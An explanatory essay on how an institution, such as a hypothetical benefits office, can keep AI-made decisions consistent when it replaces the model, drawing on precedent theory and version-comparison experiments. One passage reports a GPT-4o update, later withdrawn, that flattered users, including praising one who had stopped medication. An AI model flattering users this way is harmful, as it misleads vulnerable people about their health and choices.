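# Keeping AI decisions consistent when the model behind an institutional role is replaced

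## What happens when an institution replaces the model that decides

Courts, benefits offices, insurers and online platforms decide large numbers of similar cases, and people expect them to treat like cases alike for decades. Some of these institutions now use large language models to decide cases or to draft decisions for an official to sign. These models stay in service only briefly. Anthropic, one of the main suppliers, reports that it announced the withdrawal of most of its models about a year after releasing them. An institution may therefore keep the same rules, forms and staff but get a new model every year or two, and each new model will decide some cases differently from the last.

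A hypothetical benefits office decides claims for unemployment benefit. The law denies benefit to anyone who left a job without good cause, and the office's guidance adds only that a substantial change in working conditions can be good cause. One model has decided the office's last 10,000 claims. Its supplier then announces a date for withdrawing it, and the office replaces this model (the predecessor) with a newer one (the successor).

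Ruiz and Marsh worked day shifts in the same warehouse until their employer moved them both to nights at a week's notice. Each had a small child and nobody to look after the child at night, and each resigned without first asking for a different shift. Ruiz applied in March, and the old model granted the claim. Marsh applied in May, and the new model refused it on the ground that an employee should ask for another shift before resigning. The office had not changed its rules, its guidance or its instructions to the model between March and May.

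Neither answer is plainly wrong. The guidance doesn't cover whether an employee has to ask first, and two experienced claims officers could well disagree about it. But Marsh knows what Ruiz got, and is unlikely to find this very reassuring.

### How a model gets from rules and facts to a decision

For each claim, the office's software sends the model one long text containing instructions (act as a claims officer, answer "grant" or "refuse", give reasons), the law and guidance, and the applicant's file. Real systems put this text together in different ways. An OpenAI model for moderating online content, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a written policy and the content to classify, and returns a decision with its reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The American Arbitration Association, a US body that administers private dispute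 resolution, explains in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that it designs its prompts carefully, confines its models to defined collections of documents, and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input.

The model then calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, producing the reasons and eventually the word "refuse". The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In simplified form, the model computes p(grant | I, R, F; θ), the probability of the answer "grant" given the instructions I, the rules R and the facts F, under the weights θ. When the office switches to a successor model, it keeps I, R and F but changes θ.

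Ordinary benefits software executes a rule as code, so the same input gives the same result until someone edits the code. A language model has the rule only as text. When the text doesn't settle a question, such as whether Marsh had to ask for another shift, the model's answer depends on what it learned in training about good cause, fairness to employers and how strictly to read a rule. A replacement with different training will therefore assign different probabilities to the possible answers. This hardly matters in a lopsided case, because both models put nearly all the probability on the same answer. But if the predecessor favoured "grant" by 55 to 45, a small shift is enough to reverse the decision.

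Some of the difference comes from chance rather than the replacement. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can decide the same file differently on two runs, and the old model alone might have granted Ruiz's claim and refused Marsh's. Customers could once reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the setting from its programming interface in October 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra as a model that doesn't accept a custom value for it. To measure what the replacement changed, an office first needs to know how often the old model decided the same file differently.

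### Versions, aliases and withdrawal

A version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights, and suppliers usually identify it by a dated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is an undated name that the supplier can point to a different version. OpenAI pointed its alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026. Google switches its alias gemini-flash-latest to a new model at every release, after two weeks' notice by email. If the benefits office calls an alias, the model making its decisions can change without anyone at the office choosing to change it.

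With version pinning, the office's system calls one named version of the model until someone decides to change it. OpenAI tells developers in its *API Overview* to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots, and recommends using pinned versions together with evals, which are tests on the developer's own tasks. Google likewise recommends a specific stable model for most production applications, though it says only that such models "usually" don't change.

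Pinning fixes a model's weights, but the supplier can still change other things that can affect its answers to the same input. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists several in *Foundation Model Versioning*: the hidden instructions the supplier places ahead of the customer's text, the hardware, and the numerical precision at which the model runs. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how it encoded images for two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept the models' names and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. A benefits office that sends scanned payslips would have had reason to do so.

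Pinning also ends eventually, because suppliers withdraw old versions. Deprecation is the announcement that a version will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date it stops working. A deprecated Anthropic model still works and has a recommended replacement, while requests to a retired one fail. OpenAI calls the final stage "shutdown". Google Cloud closes a model to new access a month before its retirement date. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, a reason unrelated to the benefits office's work. If the office rents its model in the ordinary way, it can choose when to switch within the notice period, but it can't keep the old version after that.

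### Three sources of difference

Suppose the office runs all 10,000 old files through the successor before the switch, and the successor decides 400 of them differently. Churn is the share of identical cases that the two models decide differently, in either direction, so here it is 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but experiments have measured real ones. Staff then read the 400 files and sort them.

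In 150 cases, the successor corrects an error. For example, the predecessor may have overlooked a doctor's letter at the end of a long file or applied a provision that did not fit. Nevada's employment agency found similar faults while testing an AI tool for benefit appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said that both faults had since been fixed.

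In 90 files, the successor wrongly decides a case that the predecessor decided correctly, which engineers call a negative flip. A model that is better on average can still produce negative flips. The Future Society, a non-profit, reviewed 143 changelogs from five AI developers for *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* and found that updated models scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions than at their first release. These scores are averages over benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so they don't show which individual answers got worse. The paper also describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because the model had begun to flatter its users. It told one user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them.

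The remaining 160 are close cases, in which the written rules do not clearly settle the matter and careful deciders may differ. Marsh's claim is one of them. Sorting the cases also takes judgement, and a reviewer with strong views about resignations will see an error where a colleague sees a close case.

The office's accuracy on the clear cases has risen by 60 decisions in 10,000 (150 minus 90), or 0.6 of a percentage point. A report that gave only this number would show a slight improvement but omit the 400 people whose answers depended on which model decided. It would also combine changes the office should want with changes it should not. Nobody has a good reason to keep overlooking a doctor's letter for the sake of continuity, and the office will want to prevent as many of the 90 new errors as it can. In the close cases, correctness gives no guidance because either answer would be acceptable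 alone, and the remaining complaint is that Ruiz and Marsh got different ones.

### Same outcome, same reasons

Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who all work for or help oversee the dispute-resolution platform Kleros, describe a real close case in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They had two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, decide 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, using the same instruction files and decision rules. In one dispute, a user contested a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the charge to the user. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the user. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled for Lemon, on the grounds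 that a weak defence does not relieve users of proving their own claim.

The two Claude versions disagreed about who has the burden of proof, and the newer version will apply its view to every other dispute it decides. Outcomes are consistent when like cases end the same way, while reasons are consistent when the decider reads the rule the same way and relies on the same kinds of fact. The versions agreed on 88 of the 99 outcomes, but they may have reached some of the 88 for different reasons, because a stricter view of the burden of proof makes no difference when the documents all support one side. Testing both versions on less one-sided disputes would show whether they did.

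A replacement model can also interpret a rule the same way as its predecessor but reach a different outcome in the same case. Both models might interpret a rule to mean that an employee must ask for another shift before resigning, but disagree over whether a vague text message to the manager was such a request.

The reasons given in a letter matter in practice to the person who gets it. If Marsh was refused for not having asked for another shift, a co-worker in the same position knows to ask, but asking is pointless if the refusal rests on the view that childcare is never good cause. An appeal body would also look at the two letters differently. Any such comparison needs caution because a model's stated reasons are generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

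### Future, pending and decided cases

The successor will decide all future cases, meaning those not yet filed, so its decisions should be consistent with one another apart from chance. It is unclear how consistent they will be with the decisions in the 10,000 earlier cases.

The office needs a rule for cases that are still pending when the model is replaced. Suppose 600 claims are open on the day of the switch. If the successor takes over all undecided claims, two people who applied on the same morning can have their claims decided by different models because one file took longer to process. If the office goes by filing date instead, it has to run both models until the old queue is empty, which is possible only while the predecessor remains available. Some of the 600 claims will be half finished, with a summary or draft by the predecessor that no official has signed. If the successor works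 from the predecessor's summary, it will miss whatever the summary left out.

Replacing the model doesn't change cases already decided, so Ruiz keeps the benefit. But those cases still create work for the office. The rerun produced a list of 150 decisions that the office now thinks were wrong, and whether it may or must decide them again is a legal question. Marsh's lawyer can point to Ruiz's case. Someone may also appeal one of the old model's decisions after that model is retired, when the office can no longer rerun the file on it and has only what it stored at the time.

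### Roles that AI holds or assists in today

The invented office lets its model decide alone. In two real institutions with similar work, a person has to issue or approve the decision.

The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for two-party disputes decided on documents alone. It began with construction cases and now takes commercial ones too. Both parties must agree to use it. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their positions and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues, the human arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator revises the draft and issues the award. The association says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the arbitrator is responsible for catching any errors in it. Because the parties never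 see the draft or the analysis, they would have difficulty noticing if a new model began to draft differently.

Content moderation may involve less human review. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a platform's developer writes the policy, chooses what to do with the model's decisions, and builds the surrounding system, which determines whether a person looks at a given post.

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation comes closest to the invented office. Its tool reads the record of an appeal hearing, checks Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the appeals referee must approve. According to TechRadar's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, the department uses Google's Vertex AI platform rather than training its own model, so Google's retirement dates apply to it. The department lists consistency among its aims, and in an award entry, *Transforming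 Public Service* (2025), it reported that consistency across cases had "significantly improved" and that decisions took up to 75% less time. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent described the launch as still weeks away, so those results can hardly come from live appeals. A later opinion article in The Nevada Independent says that the tool is now in use.

How much the referee's approval keeps decisions consistent depends on how often referees depart from the draft. A department spokesperson said the review takes 10 to 30 minutes per case. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told the newspaper that reviewers could place too much trust in the AI's decision, though this has not yet been measured. A referee who has worked with the old model for a year might notice that the new one applies "good cause" more narrowly, but might equally well get used to it.

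Nevada's contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. That standard limits errors but does little to limit how many decisions change when the model is replaced. Suppose the old and new models decide the same 10,000 appeals, each with two possible outcomes and one right answer, and each model gets 1,000 wrong, which just meets the standard. The models could disagree on anywhere from none of the appeals, if they get the same 1,000 wrong, to 2,000, if their errors don't overlap.

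## What it means for a new decider to follow earlier decisions

Courts also replace their deciders, and litigants expect a new judge to apply much the same law as the last one. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, part of this continuity comes from stare decisis, the doctrine that a court should decide a case as earlier courts decided relevantly similar ones. A precedent is an earlier decision that counts as a reason for deciding a later case the same way. Marsh relies on precedent by pointing to the benefit that Ruiz received, even if the office has never used the word.

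People argue from precedent in many institutions besides courts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, there is no consensus on why such arguments should carry weight, or even on whether they should. Precedent makes a difference only when the new decider disagrees with the old one. If a successor model would have granted Marsh's claim anyway, the earlier decision doesn't change the outcome.

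### Binding precedents, distinguishing and overruling

A court must follow a binding precedent, but it may consider a persuasive one and then decide otherwise. Whether a precedent is binding depends largely on which court set it. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) sets out a simplified model of the civil courts of England and Wales, with the Supreme Court at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and about 170 County Courts. In this model, a decision by any of the top three courts binds that court and those below it, while a County Court decision binds no court.

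A benefits office is more like a County Court than the Supreme Court. It decides many cases, mostly on their facts, and nobody treats each decision as a statement of the law. Stare decisis therefore does not by itself oblige the successor to follow the decision on Ruiz, and an office that wants successors to follow such decisions would have to make that its policy. A looser doctrine from civil-law countries, *jurisprudence constante*, might suit such an office better. Under this doctrine, which Caputo (2026) mentions in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, something like a duty to follow arises only after a long series of similar decisions.

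A court can sometimes avoid following a binding precedent. It can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a relevant fact in the new case that the old one lacked. A court with the necessary power can also overrule the precedent, which then stops binding later courts. Another exception covers decisions made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a precedent that should have controlled them.

Lawyers disagree about how much following earlier decisions demands. The legal theorist Larry Alexander (2000), in *Stare Decisis (Update)*, describes three views. Under the loosest, a court does what it thinks best today but takes account of the expectations and claims to equal treatment that past decisions have created. A stricter view requires the court to find a principle that would produce the past results, including mistaken ones, and use it to decide the new case. Under the third, later courts apply the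 rules that earlier courts laid down, as if a legislature had made them. Alexander adds that if a court may overrule any decision it disagrees with, the two stricter views become the same as the loosest. An office that instructs its new model to follow past decisions "unless they are wrong" has the same problem, because the model will follow only the decisions it would have reached anyway.

### Why follow a decision that now looks wrong

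Lawyers usually defend stare decisis on four grounds: protecting reliance, saving effort, restraining the decider and treating people equally. These grounds carry different weight when the decider is a model.

One reason to follow earlier decisions is that people rely on them. A co-worker who has read Ruiz's letter may resign in the belief that the office will pay. This reason is fairly weak for unpublished decisions, because most applicants never see another person's file, but it is stronger where advisers or unions have noticed a pattern. Saving effort is an even weaker reason. A court that reconsidered the meaning of "good cause" in every case would get little else done, while a model can work through the question again in seconds. Following earlier decisions saves effort for the people around the model, such as claimants' advisers and the officials who check its drafts.

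A duty to follow earlier decisions stops a new judge from replacing the law with personal preference. This restraint matters most when the decider changes suddenly. A new model can shift an office's practice without any decision by a legislator or an official. A duty to follow its predecessor would at least oblige someone to notice the shift and defend it.

The remaining argument is equal treatment, which is Marsh's complaint. Christopher Peters, in *Foolish Consistency* (1996), argues that equality alone does not justify repeating a wrong decision. Suppose the predecessor had wrongly refused Ruiz, and Marsh then applied on the same facts. A second refusal would treat them equally, but it would wrong Marsh and do nothing for Ruiz. What the office owes Marsh depends on the law and on Marsh's facts. If these entitle Marsh to benefit, the office should pay, whatever it did to Ruiz. If they don't,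 having paid Ruiz by mistake is a poor reason to pay Marsh too.

One reply is that this argument works only if the earlier decision was plainly wrong. In a close case, the office does Marsh no other injustice by treating Marsh as it treated Ruiz, so equality can decide the case. If the only evidence of an error is that the successor would decide differently, the office knows that the two models differ but not which one erred. Equality therefore supports following earlier decisions in close cases, but not repeating clear errors.

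### Horty's reason model

To check whether a successor has followed earlier decisions, an office needs a definition of following that it can apply case by case. The philosopher John Horty develops one at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). His definition builds on Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), which argues that later courts must treat the earlier court as having correctly weighed the reasons in the case before it, but that the precedent does not create a rule.

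The reason model starts with factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) writes a past case as ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of all factors in the case, s is the outcome, and R is the reason, meaning the factors favouring s that the court expressly relied on.

Suppose an insurer once granted a claim for a damaged van because the driver had reported the accident on time. The driver had also supplied evidence, which favours payment too, but was partly at fault, which counts against it. Here X = {reported on time, evidence supplied, partly at fault}, R = {reported on time} and s = grant.

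The insurer knew that the driver was partly at fault and still paid because of the prompt report, so this decision ranks "reported on time" above "partly at fault". In general, a decision ranks reason V above reason U when V favours the winning side and contains R, and U consists of factors in X that favour the losing side. Rankings from all past cases go into one collection, which is inconsistent if it places one reason both above and below another. If the collection is consistent, a court may make any new decision that keeps it consistent. A case is forced when only one outcome would do so.

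A second driver reports on time and is partly at fault, but supplies no evidence. The insurer could refuse only by citing the driver's fault, which would rank "partly at fault" above "reported on time" and contradict the earlier decision. It must therefore grant the claim. A third driver has also left the premium unpaid. The earlier case did not involve an unpaid premium, so the insurer may distinguish it and refuse the third claim because of the nonpayment.

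| Claim | Factors for payment | Factors against | What the past decision requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past claim | Reported on time, evidence supplied | Partly at fault | Granted because reported on time |
| Second driver | Reported on time | Partly at fault | Grant |
| Third driver | Reported on time | Partly at fault, premium unpaid | Either outcome, but a refusal must cite the unpaid premium |

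If the insurer refuses the third driver because of the unpaid premium, it adds a new ranking, with "premium unpaid" above "reported on time". It must then refuse a fourth driver who has only those two factors. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, an earlier paper by Horty, describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons piecemeal in this way.

Horty also defines a result model, which ignores the stated reason. Under this model, an earlier decision is binding only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has every factor that favoured that side and no additional factor against it. The second driver supplied no evidence, so the insurer may refuse under this model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the reason includes every favourable factor.

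Marsh's claim is a close case under the guidance, but its factors match Ruiz's exactly. If the office treats Ruiz's case as a precedent, Marsh's is a forced case under either of Horty's models, and the successor decided it wrongly.

### A measure for a successor

An office can turn this definition into a test. Staff choose past decisions to serve as precedents, record the factors and reason in each, and work out which cases in a separate test set those precedents force. They then run the successor on the forced cases. The measure is the share that it decides the other way:

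violation rate = forced cases decided against the precedents ÷ all forced cases tested

Suppose 300 precedents dictate the outcomes of 2,500 test cases, and the successor decides 50 of them the other way. Its violation rate is 2 per cent. The office should run the predecessor on the same cases, because the old model may also depart from its own precedents. If it violates them in 30 cases, its rate is 1.2 per cent, and the replacement has raised the violation rate by 0.8 percentage points.

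Churn, by contrast, counts every changed decision, including those where the precedents allowed either answer. A successor could have high churn and a violation rate of zero if all its changes fell outside the forced cases. An office should report how many cases its precedents force as well as the violation rate, because a perfect score on twelve forced cases is little evidence of how the successor will decide ten thousand claims. Staff also need to remove precedents they now consider wrong, or the test will count the successor's corrections as violations.

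Following precedent can be defined formally for automated deciders. Di Florio and colleagues treat a system that assigns cases to one of two outcomes as a case-based reasoner, and use logic to define when its decisions respect earlier ones. Their work doesn't measure in how many of a working institution's cases precedent would force the outcome.

### Where the measure strains

The test's result depends on who records the factors. A claimant who sent the manager a vague text message may or may not have "asked for another shift". If the successor records the factors, it can avoid a precedent by describing the facts differently, and the test will show no violation. Having people record the factors, or agreeing on a fixed set before the switch, reduces this risk, though two people may also read the text message differently.

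Many factors are also matters of degree. One driver may be 10 per cent at fault and another 60 per cent, yet "partly at fault" covers both. Under the model, a decision to pay the first driver would require paying the second. Finer categories help, but each added distinction makes it easier to distinguish a new case from a precedent and leaves fewer test cases where precedent dictates the outcome.

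A successor might also reinterpret the precedent. It could say that the insurer paid the first driver because of both the prompt report and the evidence, so the decision does not cover a driver without evidence. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and shows that, without limits on it, the reason model collapses into the result model. The stated reason then no longer constrains anyone. Mullins would treat the practice as a limited form of overruling. An office could likewise treat such a reading as a departure that needs approval, even if the successor presents it as ordinary interpretation.

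A model's stated reasons may not match its computation, but this matters less for precedent than it might seem. Courts bind later courts through the reasons they publish, whatever the judge was thinking. But a successor should have to follow its predecessor's reason only after somebody in the office has checked and adopted it.

Past decisions can also conflict with each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a judgment for the plaintiff and another requires a judgment for the defendant in the same new case. A model that sometimes decides identical files differently will produce such conflicts by chance. An office that treated all 10,000 old decisions as precedents would therefore probably start with an inconsistent collection, so it is safer to use a smaller set that has been reviewed.

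Di Florio and colleagues resolve conflicts by court rank and date, broadly preferring the later decision of the higher court. If an office carelessly applied this preference when replacing a model, the successor's decisions would displace its predecessor's precedents merely because they were newer. Their rule for decisions made *per incuriam* guards against this. If a court goes against a binding precedent that it has no power to overrule, the new decision does not displace the old one for that court. An office could apply the same rule when a successor departs from precedent without approval.

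### Treating the earlier decision as true

Horty's model gives little guidance on cases that resemble a precedent without falling under it. Capps (2026) addresses these cases in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* using Bayesian probability, a method for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. A judge treats the precedent's holding as certainly true for the purposes of the case, then asks what else would be likely if it were true.

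Capps's main example imagines a US judge in 1971 who must decide whether people can sue directly under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. The Supreme Court is about to decide the same question for the Fourth Amendment, on searches and seizures. The judge doubts that either amendment allows such suits, but thinks they probably stand or fall together:

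| Possibility | Belief before the ruling | Belief after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Both amendments allow suits | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Only the Fourth does | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Only the Third does | 0.05 | 0 |
| Neither does | 0.80 | 0 |

The Supreme Court then rules that the Fourth Amendment does allow suits. The judge assigns zero probability to the two possibilities that contradict the ruling and scales up the others in proportion so that they add up to one. The judge's probability that the Third Amendment allows suits rises from 0.15 to 0.67, so the judge should now let the case proceed.

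Because the result depends on the judge's earlier beliefs, two judges can respect the same precedent and extend it differently. In another of Capps's examples, about corporate political speech, one group of judges is 60 per cent confident after a holding that a neighbouring kind of speech is protected, while another group is only 15 per cent confident after the same holding. Likewise, a successor model that is given the old decisions and perfectly follows an instruction to respect them may still decide neighbouring cases differently from its predecessor.

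Capps's judge only pretends that the precedent is certainly right. In this theory, Capps does not claim that the earlier court was reliable or say when a court should overrule. An office whose new decider is more accurate than the last may instead want to ask how much real evidence the predecessor's decision provides.

Suppose each claim has one right answer, the predecessor finds it 90 per cent of the time and the successor 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the successor is right and the predecessor wrong (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095) or the reverse (0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045), so the successor is right in about 68 per cent of disagreements. A conflicting earlier decision should therefore considerably reduce the successor's confidence in its own answer, but on average should not change that answer.

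In a harder case, the weaker predecessor's decision might change the outcome. If the successor favours refusal by only 55 to 45, and the predecessor chose to grant and was right in 60 per cent of cases of that difficulty, combining the two gives about 55 per cent for granting. But this assumes that the two models err independently, which is generous for models trained on similar data. If the successor errs only where the predecessor also erred, the successor is right whenever they disagree, and the old decision deserves no weight as evidence.

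Repeating a view adds little evidence that it is right. A hundred courts that separately reach the same view provide more evidence than one model that applies it a hundred times. When a close case has no single right answer, the predecessor's decision cannot be evidence of one. The reasons for following that decision are then reliance, restraint and equal treatment, which do not depend on which model is more accurate.

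### Precedent and training data

Caputo compares judges with AI models more generally. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human values, and jurisprudence is the theory of how judges should decide. Both try to guide decisions in situations that nobody foresaw. In this comparison, training data corresponds to precedent, since a model finds patterns in past text and extends them to a new input, much as a judge extends past cases.

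The essay pairs legal theories with alignment techniques. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges should find interpretations that fit past decisions and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo likens fit to a model's initial training, and the moral choice to Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer answers consistent with written principles. Caputo pairs Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with case-based alignment, in which people decide sample cases and a model extends their answers to new ones. Caputo recommends combining the two techniques, so that cases give content to principles that are too vague alone. "Good cause" in the benefits guidance is one such principle, and a successor model would learn more about it from a set of decided claims than from another paragraph of definition.

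The analogy is weaker for authority. A judge can follow a precedent even while thinking it wrong. Training changes which answers a model tends to give, but it doesn't mark any of them as decisions that this office made and must respect. The successor's training data may include millions of legal documents but not Ruiz. The office therefore has to supply its own precedents, and experiments have to test whether models follow them.

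### Should the successor be bound?

The case for binding a successor rests mainly on predictability and control over policy. Claimants and their advisers can learn how an office reads "good cause" only if that reading stays the same when the model is replaced. If the office wants a stricter reading, it can announce one, explain it and apply it from a stated date. If a replacement model introduces the stricter reading unannounced, people have no chance to object or adjust their plans.

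But a binding rule preserves the predecessor's mistakes along with its sound decisions, and may even extend the mistakes to new cases. Capps describes a court facing a case close to a wrong precedent that it cannot overrule. The court must either spread the error by following the precedent's logic or confine the precedent and draw an arbitrary line between similar people. Capps's answer is to do whatever would be right if the precedent were right, which sometimes means spreading the error. A successor bound to 10,000 decisions of uneven quality would face this dilemma often.

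Law also has to develop, and Rebecca Crootof warns in *Cyborg Justice* (2019) that building AI into judging could keep it from changing. Common-law courts change course partly because new judges see old questions differently and some of them have the power to act on their views. Requiring a successor model to always reproduce its predecessor's decisions removes that source of change, and officials who no longer decide cases themselves may not supply another.

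In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, would make it feasible to keep an institution's values stable for extremely long periods. The institution could do this by preserving the AI systems that carry those values. Their claim is about what would become possible, not what institutions should do, and it concerns systems much more capable than a claims model.

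Even at the scale of a benefits office, preserving the old model would achieve less than it seems to. The model would apply the same weights to every new file, but new forms of work will lead people to resign for reasons nobody considered when the office adopted it. The old weights would determine its answers in those cases, though nobody had chosen those answers as policy. Dworkin, as Caputo explains, thought that the practices serving a value can change while the value stays the same. An office that values fairness to people who resign for good cause may have to change its decisions to stay faithful to that value.

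Courts manage this tension by separating the power to distinguish from the power to overrule, and an office could do the same. The successor would follow the reviewed precedents in forced cases and could distinguish a precedent by naming the new factor. If it thought a precedent was wrong, it would send the case to an official who can overrule it, and that official would give reasons and a date when the new reading takes effect. The UK Supreme Court usually sits in a larger panel when it overrules itself, according to Di Florio and colleagues. A benefits office might need only a second signature to overrule a precedent.

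## Experiments on how many decisions change between versions

An office that wants its new model to follow reviewed precedents needs to know roughly how many decisions the replacement will change. If 10 decisions in 10,000 changed, one official could review them, but 1,000 would need a team. Researchers estimate the number by giving the same cases to two versions of a model and comparing the answers one by one. Most of their cases are exam questions, and few come from a working institution.

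### Churn, positive flips and negative flips

Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 old claims for which staff have established the right answer. The old model decided 9,000 correctly and the new model decides 9,200 correctly, so accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The new model gets 500 claims right that the old one got wrong (positive flips) and 300 wrong that the old one got right (negative flips).

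| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Churn is 800 cases in 10,000, or 8 per cent, which is four times the gain in accuracy. In yes-or-no decisions, churn is positive flips plus negative flips, and the change in accuracy is positive flips minus negative flips. If a decision has more than two possible outcomes, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which adds to churn without changing accuracy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of labels for legal contracts, a small model changed 15 of 90 labels when the researchers altered only the amount or order of the output they asked for. Nine of the changes corrected an error, three introduced one, and three replaced one wrong label with another.

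Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Dividing the 300 negative flips by all 10,000 cases gives 3 per cent, while dividing them by the 9,000 cases the old model got right gives 3.3 per cent. The less accurate the old model, the more the two rates differ. Sheng and Lu (2026) use the second method in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one of their tests, Alibaba's Qwen3 replaced the earlier Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 had answered 1,245 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those 1,245 wrong. The negative flip rate is 29.3 per cent by the second method and 12.2 per cent by the first.

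Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, study models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. They report a loss of 28.0 per cent on the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. They describe such losses as shares of the earlier model's correct judgments, but their accuracy figures show that these are shares of all cases. GPT-4o Mini was right in at most about 60 per cent of cases, so losing 28 per cent of its correct answers would have lowered accuracy by no more than 17 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points in both test collections.

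### Separating real changes from chance

Some churn comes from chance and would appear even if the office kept its old model. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of remedies for consumer complaints, sent GPT-4o-mini identical texts again and found that its decisions matched the earlier ones in 97.2 per cent of cases. If the benefits office had a similar rate of chance disagreement, some of its 8 per cent churn would come from chance rather than from the new model.

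Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separates real change from chance by having each model answer every question ten times, with some randomness switched on. The test covered two updates of small models, from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. It used 2,000 multiple-choice questions, divided equally between physics, law, psychology and economics, which gave 80,000 answers. A model's score p on a question is the share of its ten answers that were right.

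Clinical psychologists use a measure called the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than the error of the test. Cacioli applies it to each question:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) ÷ S_diff

S_diff is the expected error in the difference between the two scores, calculated as √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²). Each model's standard error of measurement, SEM, is SD × √(1 − r). SD is the standard deviation of the model's scores across questions, and r is their reliability, meaning how closely scores from one half of the ten answers match scores from the other half. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

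The benefits office could use the same index without knowing the right answers, with p as the share of runs that end in "grant". Suppose S_diff is 0.085, its value for the two Llama models. If the old model grants a claim in eight runs out of ten and the new one in three, the index is −0.5 ÷ 0.085, or about −5.9, which is a reliable change. A fall from eight runs to seven gives about −1.2, which may be chance.

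Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen, but their results changed reliably on 21.3 and 28.0 per cent of the questions, respectively. Llama improved on 11.0 per cent of the questions and got worse on 10.3 per cent, while Qwen improved on 15.3 per cent and got worse on 12.7 per cent. Llama became worse at physics and Qwen became worse at law, so a legal office that chose Qwen3 for its higher average might have got more wrong answers than before.

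Both versions were always right or always wrong on 52 per cent of the questions for Llama and 67 per cent for Qwen, so those questions could not show any change. Of the remaining questions for Qwen, 86 per cent showed a reliable change. Replacing a model seems to affect mostly the uncertain cases and to leave decisions unchanged where the model nearly always gives the same answer.

An office that runs each version only once per file will detect changes less accurately. For the Llama update, single runs without randomness missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, or 42 per cent. Single runs can miss a change because a model's most likely answer can stay the same while its probability falls. The single runs also flagged 329 questions as changed, and 83 of these, or 25 per cent, showed no reliable change. The paper's abstract describes these 83 as a quarter of the unchanged questions, but they were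 only about 5 per cent of those.

The totals of 21.3 and 28.0 per cent probably still include some chance variation. Cacioli uses one error margin for all questions, although chance variation is greatest when a model answers a question correctly half the time. On such a question, two batches of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time, which is enough to count as a reliable change. Counting only shifts of at least four answers in ten would reduce the totals to about 15 per cent of questions for Llama and 24 per cent for Qwen.

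Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to estimate how many changes in each direction chance might produce. Qwen's 254 deteriorations fell within the range expected by chance. Llama's improvements and deteriorations both exceeded it, but they add up to 591 changed questions, while the 21.3 per cent figure corresponds to 426. The Llama result is therefore less secure than the paper suggests.

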